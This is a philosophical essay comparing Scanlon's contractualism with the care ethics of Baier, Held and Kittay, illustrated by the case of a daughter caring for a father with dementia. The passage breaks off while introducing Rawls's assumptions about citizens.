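# Care ethics against contractualism: dependence, unchosen relationships and justification to others

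## What contractualism and care ethics each claim

Contractualism is a theory of right and wrong that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon has developed since the early 1980s. It holds that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Care ethics is a family of views that grew out of feminist psychology and philosophy in the same decade. Care ethicists start from the fact that everyone depends on others for years at a time, and they treat meeting the needs of particular people, within relationships, as central to morality. Many argue that theories deriving morality from a contract suit independent adults of roughly equal power better than children, sick people and those who look after them, and they present care ethics as a corrective. Whether this objection holds against Scanlon depends on what his theory claims, which the name "contractualism" describes poorly.

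### Scanlon's test

Scanlon first set out his contractualism in an essay for *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), edited by Sen and Williams, and developed it at book length in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). According to the book's formula, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* reproduces, an act is wrong if it breaks any set of principles for regulating behaviour in general "that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement". The philosopher Joshua Cohen illustrates this with lying and stealing: people can reasonably reject principles that permit either, so liars and thieves act in ways they cannot justify to others.

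In the essay in Sen and Williams, Scanlon explains the formula's qualifying words. "Informed" excludes agreement based on superstition or on false beliefs about what actions lead to. "Unforced" excludes coercion, and also agreement in which one party gives way because the others can hold out longer for better terms. "Reasonably" presupposes that anyone who objects shares the aim of finding principles that others with the same aim could not reject either. The formula refers to rejecting principles rather than accepting them because unusually self-sacrificing people may accept, without being unreasonable, a principle that treats them very badly. The test is therefore whether someone who refused the burden would be unreasonable, which matters when people give up a great deal to look after a relative.

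In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) holds that morality rests on facts about the reasons people have for accepting or rejecting principles. One person can therefore test a principle alone, by comparing those reasons. Scanlon regrets having called the theory "contractualism", because the name suggests that morality rests on an actual or hypothetical agreement.

The test begins with a principle, which for Scanlon is a claim that certain considerations are normally sufficient, or even conclusive, reason to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. In Peter Singer's example, a stranger is drowning in a pond and a passer-by could pull them out with little sacrifice. Suppose we test the principle that passers-by may walk on.

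We then ask what each individual could say against that principle. The person in the water would die under it, which is about as strong an objection as anyone can have. Objections have to be personal, so each individual can object only to what living under the principle would do to them, not on behalf of a group or total human happiness. Objections also have to rest on what Scanlon calls generic reasons, which anyone in that situation would have, and not on one individual's peculiar tastes. But they need not be about welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people can object to a principle that hands out burdens by race, even if a lottery would have left them with the same burden, because the principle fails to respect them.

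Passers-by can also object to a principle that requires them to help, because they would get wet, lose an hour and perhaps face more calls on their time. An objection justifies rejecting a principle only if it is not outweighed by the objections others have to the alternatives. Here the passer-by's objection to helping is clearly weaker than the drowning person's objection to being left. The drowning person can therefore reasonably reject any principle that permits walking on, which makes walking on wrong under contractualism.

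Comparing the burdens of different principles is harder than it looks, because the comparison has to cover the years people live under them. Scanlon considers someone who lives beside a pond where unsupervised children often play. A duty to rescue could become very burdensome for that person, especially if other passers-by fail to do their part. Scanlon leaves open whether the burden could ever cancel the duty, but he thinks it is a reason to reject any principle that doesn't require people to do something to reduce the burden, such as put up a fence or pay for a lifeguard. The person by the pond is in something like the position of a carer, who meets the needs of someone unable to meet them alone.

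The philosopher Derek Parfit gives a harder case. Grey could give White an organ, which would shorten Grey's life by a few years and lengthen White's by many more. If we compare only what each stands to gain or lose on this occasion, Grey must donate, but most people think that Grey need not. Scanlon replies that everyone living under a principle that requires such donations is a possible giver as well as a possible recipient. White could demand the organ today and might have to give it up tomorrow to someone who would gain still more. People therefore have strong reason to want secure control over their bodies and, in varying degrees, over their time and money, and this reason counts in the comparison along with the years of life.

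Scanlon grants that the balance in this case is open to dispute, and that such judgements can be less clear than the verdict they are supposed to explain. This seems a real weakness, because how much the theory can require of a son or daughter will depend on these judgements, and the formula does not settle them.

Scanlon has also changed his mind about how to compare objections. He used to compare them strictly one to one, so numbers could not count directly. He now thinks that a principle allowing a rescuer to save one stranger on one rock rather than five on another does not take everyone's reasons into account. The objections must still be those of individuals, but one person's objection may now have to be judged in light of several others'.

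Scanlon argues that we have reason to follow principles no one could reasonably reject because people who live by them stand in a relation of mutual recognition, in which each treats the others as owed a justification. If someone complains about an act these principles allow, Scanlon says we can reply that its justification takes their reasons "just as seriously as anyone else's".

By the time of his 1998 book, Scanlon was offering his theory as an account of only one part of what people call morality, which he named "what we owe to each other". Scanlon (2025), in *Morality and Responsibility*, again lists failing to care about one's children among the moral faults that lie outside this part. Beings that cannot argue for themselves can still have claims under the theory, because Scanlon's 1982 essay allows a trustee to reject principles on their behalf.

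### Three theories that use the idea of a contract

Contract theories have at least three branches, which differ over who the parties are, what motivates them and what they know. Critics often discuss these theories in general, without separating the branches.

| | Contractarianism (Hobbes, Gauthier) | Rawls's theory of justice | Contractualism (Scanlon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the parties are | Bargainers who can help or harm one another | Rational choosers picking principles for a society of cooperating citizens | The individuals a principle would affect |
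| What moves them | Their own advantage | Their own advantage, without knowing where it lies | The wish to justify themselves to others |
| What they know | Their own position and bargaining strength | General facts, but not their own talents, social position or values | Their own circumstances |
| What they settle | Terms of cooperation that benefit each party | Principles for a society's basic institutions | Which acts are wrong |

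Contractarianism goes back to Thomas Hobbes in the seventeenth century, and its best-known recent defender is David Gauthier. Beaudry's *Disability and Contractual Expectations* describes it as the view that people negotiate because others can both harm and benefit them, and that morality consists of the terms that leave each of them better off. Justifying oneself to others is then useful as a means of getting their cooperation. Scanlon calls his own theory "interactive", meaning that the strength of one person's objection depends on the reasons of the people who would bear the alternatives. He counts Gauthier's theory as one without this feature, in which a party gives weight to other people's reasons only if the party happens to care about those people or stands to be affected by what they do.

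John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), also has self-interested parties, but places them behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides who they are. Since each might turn out to be anyone, each has a selfish reason to protect people in every position in society. Rawls conceived of these people as "fully cooperating members of society over a complete life", a phrase that Beaudry quotes and the philosopher Eva Kittay has criticized.

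Scanlon needs no veil, because his parties already want to find principles that others could not reasonably reject. In his essay in Sen and Williams, he also objects that the veil turns a question among many people into one person's self-interested choice. A chooser who does not know which life will be theirs might accept a society with a high average standard of living and a few dreadful lives, because the odds are good. Rawls argued that a rational chooser would refuse the gamble. Scanlon argues that the matter should not depend on anyone's attitude to gambling. The people who actually lead the dreadful lives can still object, and telling them that the odds were good does not answer their objection.

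The objection that morality is not a deal struck for mutual advantage applies to Gauthier but mostly not to Scanlon. A care ethicist who disagrees with Scanlon has to criticize something else, such as the comparison of generic reasons or the idea that justification is what people chiefly owe one another.

### Care ethics

Care ethics began with two books of the 1980s. In *In a Different Voice* (1982), the psychologist Carol Gilligan disputed the work of her mentor Lawrence Kohlberg, who had ranked moral reasoning by how far it had advanced toward universal principles and had found that girls scored lower than boys. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* recounts how two children, Jake and Amy, responded when asked, in one of Kohlberg's puzzles, whether a man called Heinz should steal an overpriced drug to save his wife. Jake said he should, because life matters more than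 property. Amy feared that Heinz would go to prison and leave his wife in fresh trouble, and thought he should try to persuade the druggist instead. Gilligan took Amy's answer as a different and equally legitimate kind of moral reasoning. Nel Noddings, in *Caring* (1984), built an ethics on the relation between the "one-caring" and the "cared-for", and denied that the one-caring could learn what to do from universal principles. Both writers linked this way of thinking with women, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Ethics*, Gilligan now calls it a "human voice".

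Care ethicists have never agreed on a single formula like Scanlon's. The closest equivalent is a list of common claims that Stephanie Collins drew up in 2015. Bennett (2023) quotes the list in *Degrees of Care* but warns that not every care ethicist holds all of its claims. Care ethicists disagree in particular about whether care ethics can cover the whole of morality or only supplements other theories. Three of their ideas matter most for the dispute with contractualism.

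One claim of care ethics is that relationships partly constitute the self. Kittay (2011) calls this a "relational self" in *The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability*. Being her father's daughter, for example, is part of who a woman is, rather than something she takes on after she is already an independent chooser. Kittay concludes that breaking a valued connection is itself a moral harm, which talk of violated rights tends to leave out. She adds that many of these relationships are unchosen and between people of unequal power.

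Care ethicists also attend to particular needs. On Collins's list, responsibilities come directly from relationships between particular people, and at least some of them aim at what a particular vulnerable person needs rather than at the rights all rational agents share. Knowing that old people in general need food and company is of limited use to someone whose mother will eat only if the radio is off. Care ethicists therefore worry that the contractualist's question, what anyone in a given position would have reason to want, is too general, however fair it may be.

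The remaining idea is that emotion is a source of moral knowledge. Kohlberg's tradition treated feeling as something to outgrow in favour of principle. Kittay holds that moral deliberation requires empathy, emotional responsiveness and attentive perception as well as reason. An Oxford University Press chapter summary attributes to Virginia Held, another leading care ethicist, the stronger claim that emotion helps people discover what morality requires as well as moving them to do it. This is plausible at least for close relationships. Someone fond of a confused old man may notice that he is frightened of the bath, and so learn that he needs a different way of washing, well before he could tell anyone.

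"Care" has several meanings, and arguments on both sides go wrong when they switch between them. Kittay distinguishes care as a labour, an attitude and a virtue. The labour is the skilled work of maintaining others, or oneself, in a condition of need. The attitude is a warm bond with another person and a concern for how that person fares. The virtue is a standing disposition to turn from one's own situation to that of whoever needs care, and it can extend to strangers. A nurse may do the labour without the attitude, though Kittay doubts that the result will be good care, because a carer who is not open to the other person will miss what that person needs. The distinction also matters in practice, because a government can pay for the labour but can hardly require the attitude.

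Even what counts as the labour of care is disputed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a very broad definition by Joan Tronto and Berenice Fisher, which includes everything people do to maintain and repair their world, with a narrow one by Diemut Bubeck, which includes only face-to-face work on needs that the person could not possibly meet alone. Noddings adds that the cared-for must recognise the care, though a general glow of well-being is enough. Bennett thinks recognition should not be a necessary condition and prefers to say that care comes in degrees. Bennett's view seems safer for people whose minds are failing, since a carer may do everything well and get no sign of recognition.

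### Ana, Luis and Marco

Suppose Luis has advanced dementia and cannot get through a day without help. His daughter Ana has left paid work to look after him. Her brother Marco lives abroad and contributes nothing.

A contractualist asks whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that lets one adult child leave a parent's care entirely to another. Ana has an obvious objection to this principle, while Marco has objections to any principle that would make him send money or come home. Someone else would have to voice any objection Luis has. A care ethicist starts with Luis, what he needs and who is close enough to notice. She then asks what Marco owes as a son and a brother, though he chose neither role, and who should look after Ana while she looks after Luis.

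## Baier and Held: most moral relations are neither equal nor chosen

Luis depends on his daughter, Ana, and neither of them chose this relationship. He cannot bargain with her, and she could do him serious harm without anyone finding out. In the 1980s the New Zealand philosopher Annette Baier and the American political philosopher Virginia Held argued that relationships like this make up much of moral life, and that theories built around agreements between equals describe them badly. Baier wrote mainly on David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher who traced morality to feeling. Her alternative to contract centres on trust, and Held's on the relationship between a mother and a child.

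### Baier's four complaints

Baier (1987), in *The Need for More than Justice*, begins with something odd. Black people and women had only recently won equal rights, so one might expect them to put justice above everything else, yet some of the most outspoken philosophers questioning its supremacy came from these groups. Baier was one of them. She does not want to give justice up. She thinks that it is one virtue among many, and that it may need the others in order to deliver its own benefits. Her main target is the liberal tradition that runs from Kant to Rawls, and her argument goes roughly like this:

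1. A morality has to guide people in the relationships they actually have, and it has to produce a next generation able to live by it.
2. Many of these relationships are between people of unequal power, and many are ones that nobody chose.
3. Liberal theories of justice treat dealings between independent equals as the core of morality, and reach other relationships only by extension.
4. The extension hides what people of unequal power owe one another, and a morality that consists of nothing else may make people unfit for other relationships.

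Baier concludes that justice needs care alongside it from the start. Few people would deny the first two premises, so whether the argument succeeds depends on the others, which she supports with four complaints.

One of Baier's objections is to the individualism of the liberal tradition, which assumes that people can and should pursue their own good in their own way, under laws that enforce contracts and prevent interference. She replies that for the very young and others with little power, non-interference can amount to neglect. If Ana respected Luis's right to be left alone and did nothing more, he would die within days. A liberal can answer that Luis also has a right to be helped, but a list of rights does not settle who should help him or what sort of person would do it well.

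Baier also objects to pretending that unequal parties are equal. Theorists who start from relations between equals must also account for parents and children, doctors and patients, and large and small states, and they usually do so by treating the weaker party as a virtual equal. A child counts as a future adult, and a dying man as the continuation of his stronger self. Baier grants that this often protects the weak, but she worries that it hides the question of how people should treat those who have much more or much less power than they do. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self* (2013), Adrian Piper, who criticises Baier from a Kantian position, summarises the worry as the claim that when we pretend these imbalances do not exist, we often do violence to ourselves as well as to the other person.

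Suppose a social worker asks what Luis would have agreed to when he was well. The question may help with a decision about surgery, but it is much less help to Ana at three in the morning, when Luis is frightened and wants to walk out of the front door, and she has to decide how firmly to hold his arm. She needs to know how to use her greater strength decently, and a theory that treats the two of them as equals gives her little guidance on that.

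Baier also fears that liberal morality makes people unfit for other relationships. Those who live by this morality alone, she worries, will come to resemble the people its theories assume, who take no interest in each other's interests. Yet somebody has to take an interest in the next generation's. Baier argues that the tradition could overlook this because women, whom she describes as an unnoticed moral proletariat, did the work at home. Her fear is partly a psychological prediction, but she gives no real evidence for it, and people brought up on liberal principles may make perfectly good parents.

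It is easier to defend the more modest claim that these theories contain very little about how to raise the kind of people they assume exist. Baier's argument for this claim, as Piper reports it, is that a duty to keep promises presupposes that someone has brought people up to take promises seriously, which requires loving parents. But a theory centred on obligation cannot easily include an obligation to love, because philosophers generally hold that people are obliged to do only what they can do, and people cannot love at will.

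Baier objects that liberal theories exaggerate the scope of choice. Children do not choose their parents, later generations do not choose earlier ones, and people who give care have often not chosen their responsibilities. In a passage that Piper quotes, Baier mentions parents who care for "the children they in fact have". Even a couple who planned to have a child did not choose that particular child, with that temperament or illness.

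Baier's remaining complaint is about the ranking of reason over feeling, which assumes that people's passions do not matter as long as their rational wills can control them. Such control might be enough for a father who rarely sees his children and only has to keep his temper, but the parent who does most of the child-rearing also needs to love them.

All four complaints apply well to Gauthier's bargainers and fairly well to Rawls's cooperating citizens. They are harder to make against Scanlon, whose parties need not be selfish or equally strong.

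### Trust as accepted vulnerability

Baier had already described an alternative in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). She says that she started thinking about trust because of a talk on promising that Scanlon gave in Pittsburgh in 1984 and a few remarks of Hume's. Moral philosophers had written a great deal about cooperation, but she could find no general account of when trust is right or wrong.

For Baier, trusting someone means relying on their good will and so being exposed if it runs out. She therefore defines trust, as a first approximation, as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or to a mere lack of good will. Kant's neighbours, by contrast, relied only on his regular habits when they used them as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down.

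People accept the vulnerability that comes with trust because they cannot look after everything they care about alone. They need other people's help with their health, reputation and children, and anyone close enough to help can also do harm. Baier analyses trust as a three-part relation in which one person trusts another with something valued. The trusted person has discretion over how to look after it, within limits that normal people can pick up without being told. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple exceeds those limits, however kind the intention.

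Discretion makes trust useful but also makes abuse hard to detect. Ana decides when Luis eats, what to tell his doctor and how long to leave him alone in the afternoon. If she began to neglect him out of resentment, an outsider would have trouble telling the neglect from a tired woman's honest mistakes.

Infant trust is central to Baier's case because it cannot be the product of an agreement. She reasons that some trust must be innate, since a newborn that resisted all offers of food would not survive. Trust is also much easier to maintain than to start, so creating it out of complete distrust would be a miracle. Infant trust is harder to explain if trust is defined in terms of acceptance, because a newborn may not be able to accept anything. In *Response to Olli Lagerspetz*, Baier (1997) says that acceptance includes a near-welcoming of one's situation, free of anxiety or resentment, as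 well as the voluntary act, but she asks whether even this is too complex to attribute to a newborn. The definition may need stretching to cover newborns, but any definition in terms of agreement would need stretching much further.

The parent's side of the relation does not look like a contract either, because a parent's duty does not depend on expecting anything back from the child. Baier observes that a parent who learned that the child would die within ten years would have the same responsibility. Grown children and ageing parents may make explicit agreements about who will do what, but these cannot turn the earlier care into half of an exchange. On this view, whatever Ana owes Luis, she does not owe it in return for the care she received as a child.

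Baier treats contract as a limit case of trust, in which people run fewer risks for the sake of lesser goods. People normally cannot trust at will. When a stranger says "trust me", we either do so already or want a reason. A promise provides one, because custom and the threat of losing one's reputation allow people to trust a stranger for a limited time on a limited matter. A contract also makes explicit what each side will do and what damages will follow if they don't, which minimizes both sides' vulnerability.

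Most trust is implicit. A householder who lets in a plumber trusts him not to plant explosives in the basement, though no one would think to put this in a contract. Even promises require judgement beyond their wording. Baier says she would feel let down by a friend who left a suddenly sick mother alone to keep a promise to help with moving house, and would accept no further promises from that friend.

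Baier has further reasons for thinking that contract cannot be the foundation of morality. Promising presupposes older and less voluntary forms of trust, such as trust in family and friends. According to an argument that Piper reports, threats cannot replace trust, because someone has to coerce the coercers into doing their job, and so on, until people simply trust somebody without a threat. Baier (1994), in *The possibility of sustaining trust*, adds that contractarians who reduce morality to a hypothetical agreement must already assume that breaking a promise is wrong. This seems right about any theory in which the agreement binds people because they have committed themselves to it. Gauthier tries to avoid the problem by arguing that keeping agreements is rational for people who want to gain from cooperation. Scanlon does not face the problem in this form, because nobody in his theory is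 bound by having agreed.

*Trust and Antitrust* also gives an unflattering explanation of why philosophers focused on contract. Baier says that the great moral theorists were mostly men who had few adult dealings with women, and that they took as their model an all-male club whose members want to read the newspaper in peace. Slaves, young children and the mentally incompetent did not fully possess the right to make promises, and for married women it was often limited to the marriage vow. Baier concedes that these claims need more defence than she gives them. If they are true, they explain an oversight, but they do not show that contract theory is false.

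### A test for decent trust

Baier does not think trust is always good. Gangs need it, and slave-owners trusted slaves to cook for them. A community held together by trust but without justice may be just a group of people who blackmail and exploit each other. She therefore looks for a way to tell decent trust from corrupt trust.

Baier gives the example of a husband who leaves the care of the children to his wife. He may rely on her love for them, which he shares, or on her fear, because he controls the money and could leave her destitute if she crossed him. She may rely on him never noticing that she brings up the children in ways he would forbid. Baier asks what would happen if each found out what the other was relying on. A wife who realised that her husband was counting on her fear would look for ways to be less exposed to him, and a husband who learned that his wife was counting on his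 gullibility would become less gullible. Love, shared concern for the children and professional pride tend to survive such knowledge or even grow stronger. Baier's test is that a trust relationship is morally bad to the extent that either party relies on qualities in the other that would weaken if the other knew about it.

The test also applies to Ana and her brother Marco, who trusts her to look after their father. If he relies on her love for Luis, she can know this without loving Luis any less. But suppose he stays abroad because he is confident that she would feel too guilty ever to stop. Baier notes that trust can collapse when people learn that others are counting on their unreciprocated generosity. If Ana overheard Marco telling a friend this, she would probably tell him that it was his turn. In that case something is wrong between them, and we can see this without asking whether Marco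 ever agreed to anything.

Baier acknowledges that the test has limits. It covers two people at a time, although every relationship belongs to a network of others, and it offers little guidance on brief encounters between strangers. It allows for cases where some fear or ignorance is proper, as when people trust the police to deter crime or intelligence officers to keep secrets. Applying the test can also damage healthy trust, which may not survive a long and painful inspection. Baier suggests that it may be wiser to wait until some distrust exists before applying it, but she admits that this is a very risky bet on the justice of the system one lives in.

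### Whether the test is a form of justifiability

A reader for the journal that published *Trust and Antitrust* objected that Baier's test reintroduces contract, since it seems to treat each relationship as a hypothetical agreement with all its terms spelled out. Baier answers that tests of what can be openly expressed are not exclusive to contractualists. They assume self-interested parties and make explicit the services that each will provide. She leaves the parties' motives open and does not require anyone to list services. In her test, the psychological fact on which each party relies, such as the other's love or fear, must survive being made explicit.

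This reply works against contractarians, whom Baier calls "contractualist". It does much less to separate her from Scanlon, who assumes neither selfishness nor an exchange. Baier also concedes that her test generalises one part of contract morality, the rule that force and fraud make a contract invalid. Scanlon's formula has a similar requirement, since the agreement it describes must be informed and unforced. Someone who relies on another person's ignorance or fear is usually doing something they could not justify to that person.

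Baier's test still differs from Scanlon's. Hers predicts how knowledge would affect people's motives, whereas Scanlon asks what people have reason to object to. A wife whose upbringing has thoroughly taught her to serve might not mind learning that her husband counts on her servility, so the marriage would pass Baier's test. Baier tries to prevent this by assuming a normal psychology that includes a fair amount of pride, and she admits that if she is wrong about human nature, "all sorts of horrendous forms of trust" may pass. Scanlon does not need this assumption, because the wife's generic reasons for objecting count whether or not she feels them.

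The obvious fix is to ask what people would have good reason to resent, rather than what they would in fact resent. This would make Baier's test a kind of justifiability test, but a narrower one than Scanlon's, because it covers only objections from people within the relationship. Two burglars who trust each other completely would pass it, even if the people they rob had good reason to object.

Baier objected to Scanlon directly. According to Piper, Baier's main complaint was that people's behaviour gives no evidence that they accept the principles he proposes, or want anything so restrictive. Piper replies that the pressing question is not what people actually accept. This reply seems correct, because people may violate principles they have no good reason to reject.

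### Piper's Kantian criticism

Piper concedes to Baier that a familial model, in which people are interdependent and unequal in power, fits actual lives much better than a contractual one. It fits even the men the tradition had in mind, who, Piper points out, are just as dependent as women and just as involved in intimate relationships. Piper also grants that Baier makes a forceful case for the scope of her account of trust, which is meant to cover dealings between unequals that contract theories cannot explain.

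Piper objects that Baier needs the ideas she attacks. She argues that only concepts such as freedom, equality and individual rights let us understand what is wrong with neglecting mothers' contribution, or with giving children too much responsibility for their age. She therefore wants to keep both models, with the familial one as a lower-level generalisation under a more abstract contract theory. She also argues, rightly, that Baier misreports Kant, who never held that morality requires only the control of passions. In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant says that we have an indirect duty to cultivate our sympathetic feelings and should not avoid the places where poor and sick people are.

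Piper's argument about equality seems half right. Baier objects to theories that treat people as equally powerful when they are not, which is different from objecting to equal moral standing. When she protests that men exploited women's trustworthiness, she assumes that women matter as much as men do, so she does need equal standing. But one can believe in equal standing without believing in any contract. Utilitarians, for example, count everyone's well-being equally, and their theory contains no agreement. So Piper has shown that Baier needs a principle of equality, but not that care belongs under a contract theory.

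Piper also grants that the assumptions of contract theory cannot provide the practical guidance that Baier expects of a moral theory. Ana needs that guidance at the front door, and the abstract principle that she and Luis have equal standing does not settle how firmly she should hold his arm, though it does explain why she may not lock him in a room for her own convenience.

### Held's mothering person and child

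Held opens *Non-contractual Society* (1987) by claiming that contemporary society is "in the grip of contractual thinking". She says the leading accounts of rationality start with independent individuals who are self-interested or indifferent to each other, and hold that it is often rational for them to make contracts. She calls this individual "economic man". Held starts instead with a "mothering person" and a child, and considers how society looks from there. Men can be mothering persons too. She avoids the word "parenting" for the time being because it suggests that men and women already share the work equally.

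The two starting points differ first in how voluntary they are. Economic man enters an arrangement when it suits him and leaves when it no longer does. A child cannot choose the relationship, and for most of history mothers had little choice either. Held thinks that mothering should be voluntary, but even a woman who freely decided to have a child cannot go back to being unaffected by the child's existence.

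Neither mother nor child can be replaced, whereas in a market one supplier is as good as another who offers the same thing at the same price. A mother whose child has died does not recover her loss by having another, and a child does not regard a more efficient mother as an improvement. Parents also do not usually raise children to get something in return. Held cites the gerontologist Elaine Brody, who said that in survey after survey 80 to 90 per cent of old people did not want to be a burden on their children. Held acknowledges, though, that some societies put great pressure on children to care for their parents in turn.

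Equality takes another form in this relation. Economic men are equal because they have the same rights to make and enforce contracts. A household of two adults, several small children and a grandparent should not settle most questions by majority vote or give all its members the same rights to decide, but Held argues that they are still owed equal consideration and respect. She therefore separates equal consideration from equal decision-making rights without relying on a contract, a distinction that Baier's critics say Baier lacks.

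Economic man begins alone and has to work out how to form ties with others, whereas mother and child begin with a tie that envelops them both. The child has to become gradually more separate, and the mothering person has to recover some life of her own, as Ana does when she manages to get an hour alone.

Held's treatment of power is perhaps the most original part of the comparison. A mothering person has a great deal of power over a small child in the usual sense, the ability to bend others to one's will, but it is of little use for her main purpose, which is to enable the child to act well without her. The child also has the strongest claim on her attention when the child is weakest, in infancy and illness, whereas bargainers with the least to offer or threaten with can demand the least.

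Economic man meets most of his obligations to others by leaving them alone. But an infant left alone will starve, and a two-year-old will soon get hurt. Held thinks this shows the weakness of any view on which respect for others consists mainly in not interfering with them.

Held concludes from this that society at large should change too. Philosophers have tended to apply the principles of the market to the home, and she proposes bringing some of the home's concern and trust into public life. Contracts would remain in a limited area, but would no longer be the model for society or morality as a whole. Part of this conclusion follows from the comparison: if economic man cannot describe how people come to exist and grow up, he is a poor general model of human relations. It does not follow that the household is a good model for public life, because showing that bargaining is the wrong way to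 treat an infant does not show how to treat a tenant or a voter.

### Care as the wider network

Held (2006) later gave justice a more definite place, arguing in *The Ethics of Care* that universal rules suit some areas, such as law, but may be inappropriate in others, such as family and friendship. She does not assume that whatever happens in families is good, because existing caring practices usually take place in conditions of domination, too much empathy can lead to wrongful self-denial, and benevolent concern can turn into control. She therefore wants an *ethics* of care, with standards for judging caring relationships. In a good one, people act for "self-and-other together" rather than selfishly or altruistically.

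Held now sees care as the wider network to which justice and contract belong. Care can exist without justice, as it did in families for centuries, but justice depends on care, because without it no child would survive and there would be nobody to treat justly. This shows that care comes first in time, but not that it should take priority when the two conflict. Justice also depends on people having food, yet no one infers that food is the most basic moral value.

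A better argument is Held's point that a society which really respects rights must consist of people connected enough to care whether others' rights are respected. A constitution protects very little if nobody minds when officials ignore it. The argument also fits Baier's claim that contracts depend on forms of trust which no contract creates. It leaves open what to do when care and justice conflict, for example when a hospital nurse could move her own father up the waiting list. Held says that the claims of particular people can be compelling regardless of universal principles, but that how to reconcile them with universal justice still "needs to be addressed".

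### Whether mothering is a model for adults

Held developed the mothering model at greater length in *Feminist Morality* (1993). The philosopher Ann Cudd, who reviewed the book, judged that Held had failed to establish a distinctively feminist moral theory, to show that the mother and child are a useful paradigm for society, or to refute contractualist liberalism. Held's claim about the paradigm is the most vulnerable to criticism. A mother rightly makes many decisions for a small child and often overrules the child. An official who treated citizens this way would insult them, even with the best intentions, because adults are entitled to argue and to refuse help.

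Held can reply that she never wanted officials to mother anyone and proposes carrying over only some features of the relation between mother and child. The mother's authority should not carry over, nor should the special attachment that makes her child irreplaceable to her, since a tax inspector ought to treat everyone alike. That leaves the ideas that we can fail people by leaving them alone, and that those with power should use it to build up other people's abilities. Both are worth having, but we can defend them by pointing to the harm neglect and domination do to adults, and it is not clear that the comparison with motherhood adds much more than a vivid illustration.

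The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams raises a different difficulty in a 1996 article on Held's *Feminist Morality*. Held hopes to remake public life on the model of private relationships, but public demands have already shaped those relationships, often for the worse. If mothers do most of the caring because of how employers and governments have arranged things, a society modelled on the family will copy that arrangement. Held's later insistence that care ethics should not idealise the family partly answers this objection. But it also means that we need a standard for identifying good families before we can learn from them, and we would then be relying more on that standard than on the model of the family.

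A further objection, which Koehn makes in *Rethinking Feminist Ethics*, is that ethics of care and trust favour the perspective of the carer and the truster over that of the person cared for or trusted. Disability activists have made a related complaint about the word "care". Held describes mothering mainly through what the mothering person does and aims at, so her version seems open to this objection. Baier's test does better here because it involves examining what each party relies on in the other.

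The mothering model is most tempting, and perhaps most misleading, when applied to someone like Luis, who needs help with washing and eating as a small child does. Held's mothering person uses her power to make herself gradually unnecessary, but Ana cannot do that because Luis will need her more each year. Luis also has sixty years of adult life behind him. If he always hated being fussed over, Ana has a reason not to fuss over him now that no mother could have with a newborn. Baier warned against treating the dying as though they were still their former selves, but it would be just as much of a mistake to ignore who Luis used to be.

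## Kittay: what dependence demands of a theory of justice

Ana can spend her days meeting Luis's needs only if somebody helps meet hers. Baier and Held were mostly concerned with how the stronger person in such a relationship should treat the weaker one. In *Love's Labor*, first published in 1999, Kittay (2020) asks what the rest of society owes to both of them. Like Baier, she thinks the leading theories of justice go wrong by starting from independent equals. Her main target is Rawls rather than Scanlon. She wants to supplement Rawls's theory so that it covers people who depend on others and the people who look after them, not to replace justice with care.

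Kittay calls her argument the dependency critique. It draws on her life with her daughter Sesha, who has cerebral palsy and severe intellectual disabilities. Sesha cannot speak, and cannot walk or dress without help. Kittay adds that Sesha loves music, bathing, good food and company.

### How caring makes the carer dependent

Dependence is a phase of every life. Kittay (1995) points out that it may last for years, as in early childhood, or only as long as an illness, and that it may affect one part of a person's life or all of it. Customs and prejudices can make it better or worse, but no culture that lasts beyond one generation can avoid it. It also creates a great deal of work. Reiheld (2015) reports in *Just Caring for Caregivers* that friends and family look after three-quarters of people with dementia, and that ten million Americans were doing so in 2007.

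Kittay's analysis involves three parties. The dependant, whom she calls the "charge", cannot survive or thrive without help. The carer, or "dependency worker", gives that help. The provider supplies the money and other resources that both live on, and may be a husband, another relative or the state.

Ana needs a provider because caring for Luis takes up the time and freedom she would need to support herself. He may need her at any hour, so she cannot fit his care around a job, and she loses her wages and in time her professional standing. She also has to set her own wishes aside, since good carers, as Kittay puts it in *Equality, Dignity and Disability*, make themselves transparent to the other person's needs. Yet she still needs food, rent, sleep and company, and she comes to rely on other people for them. This reliance of a carer on others is called secondary dependency.

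Luis is dependent because of what has happened to his brain. Ana is healthy and capable, and is dependent only because she cares for him. In an interview for Careful Thinking's *Disability, dependency, and care*, Kittay recalls that thinking about this kind of dependence showed her why women who care for dependants cannot be the free, equal and independent actors whom political philosophers take for granted.

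Secondary dependency also weakens the carer's bargaining position. Kittay explains how using the idea of "cooperative conflicts", which the economist Amartya Sen discussed in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987). Members of a household usually do better by cooperating than by splitting up, so they all have an interest in reaching some arrangement. But their interests conflict over how to share the work, money and leisure, because some arrangements are better for one member and some for another. Which one they settle on depends partly on each member's fallback position, meaning what that person would have if they reached no agreement. A member who would be ruined by a breakdown therefore has to accept worse terms than one who would lose little.

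Suppose Marco starts sending Ana money every month. They both gain, because Ana can pay the rent and Marco can stay abroad knowing that their father is well cared for. Then Marco decides to send less. If Ana rejects the new terms and the arrangement collapses, Marco keeps his whole salary, while she has no income and still has to care for Luis. Her only real threat is to stop caring for him, which would hurt Luis long before it hurt Marco. She is too attached to Luis to do that, and Marco knows it, so the attachment that makes her a good carer also weakens her bargaining position.

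How people see each other's contributions matters too. According to a summary of Sen's work that the STEPS Centre quotes, people widely accept the unequal treatment of women as legitimate because they regard women's household contributions as marginal. Nobody records the nights when Luis did not fall, while Marco's transfer appears on a bank statement.

The argument fits Ana well, but secondary dependency comes in degrees. A carer with savings or a secure job to go back to can refuse bad terms much more easily than one without either. Kittay can accept this point, which implies that public support for carers would give them more say within their families as well as more money.

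### What Rawls assumes about citizens

Rawls wanted to stop morally irrelevant accidents, such as race and class, from deciding how people's lives go, as Martha Nussbaum points out in her 2001 review of *Love's Labor* for The New York Review of Books. Having a body that needs a lot of help, or a parent who does, looks like another such accident, so he might seem an odd person to attack on these grounds.

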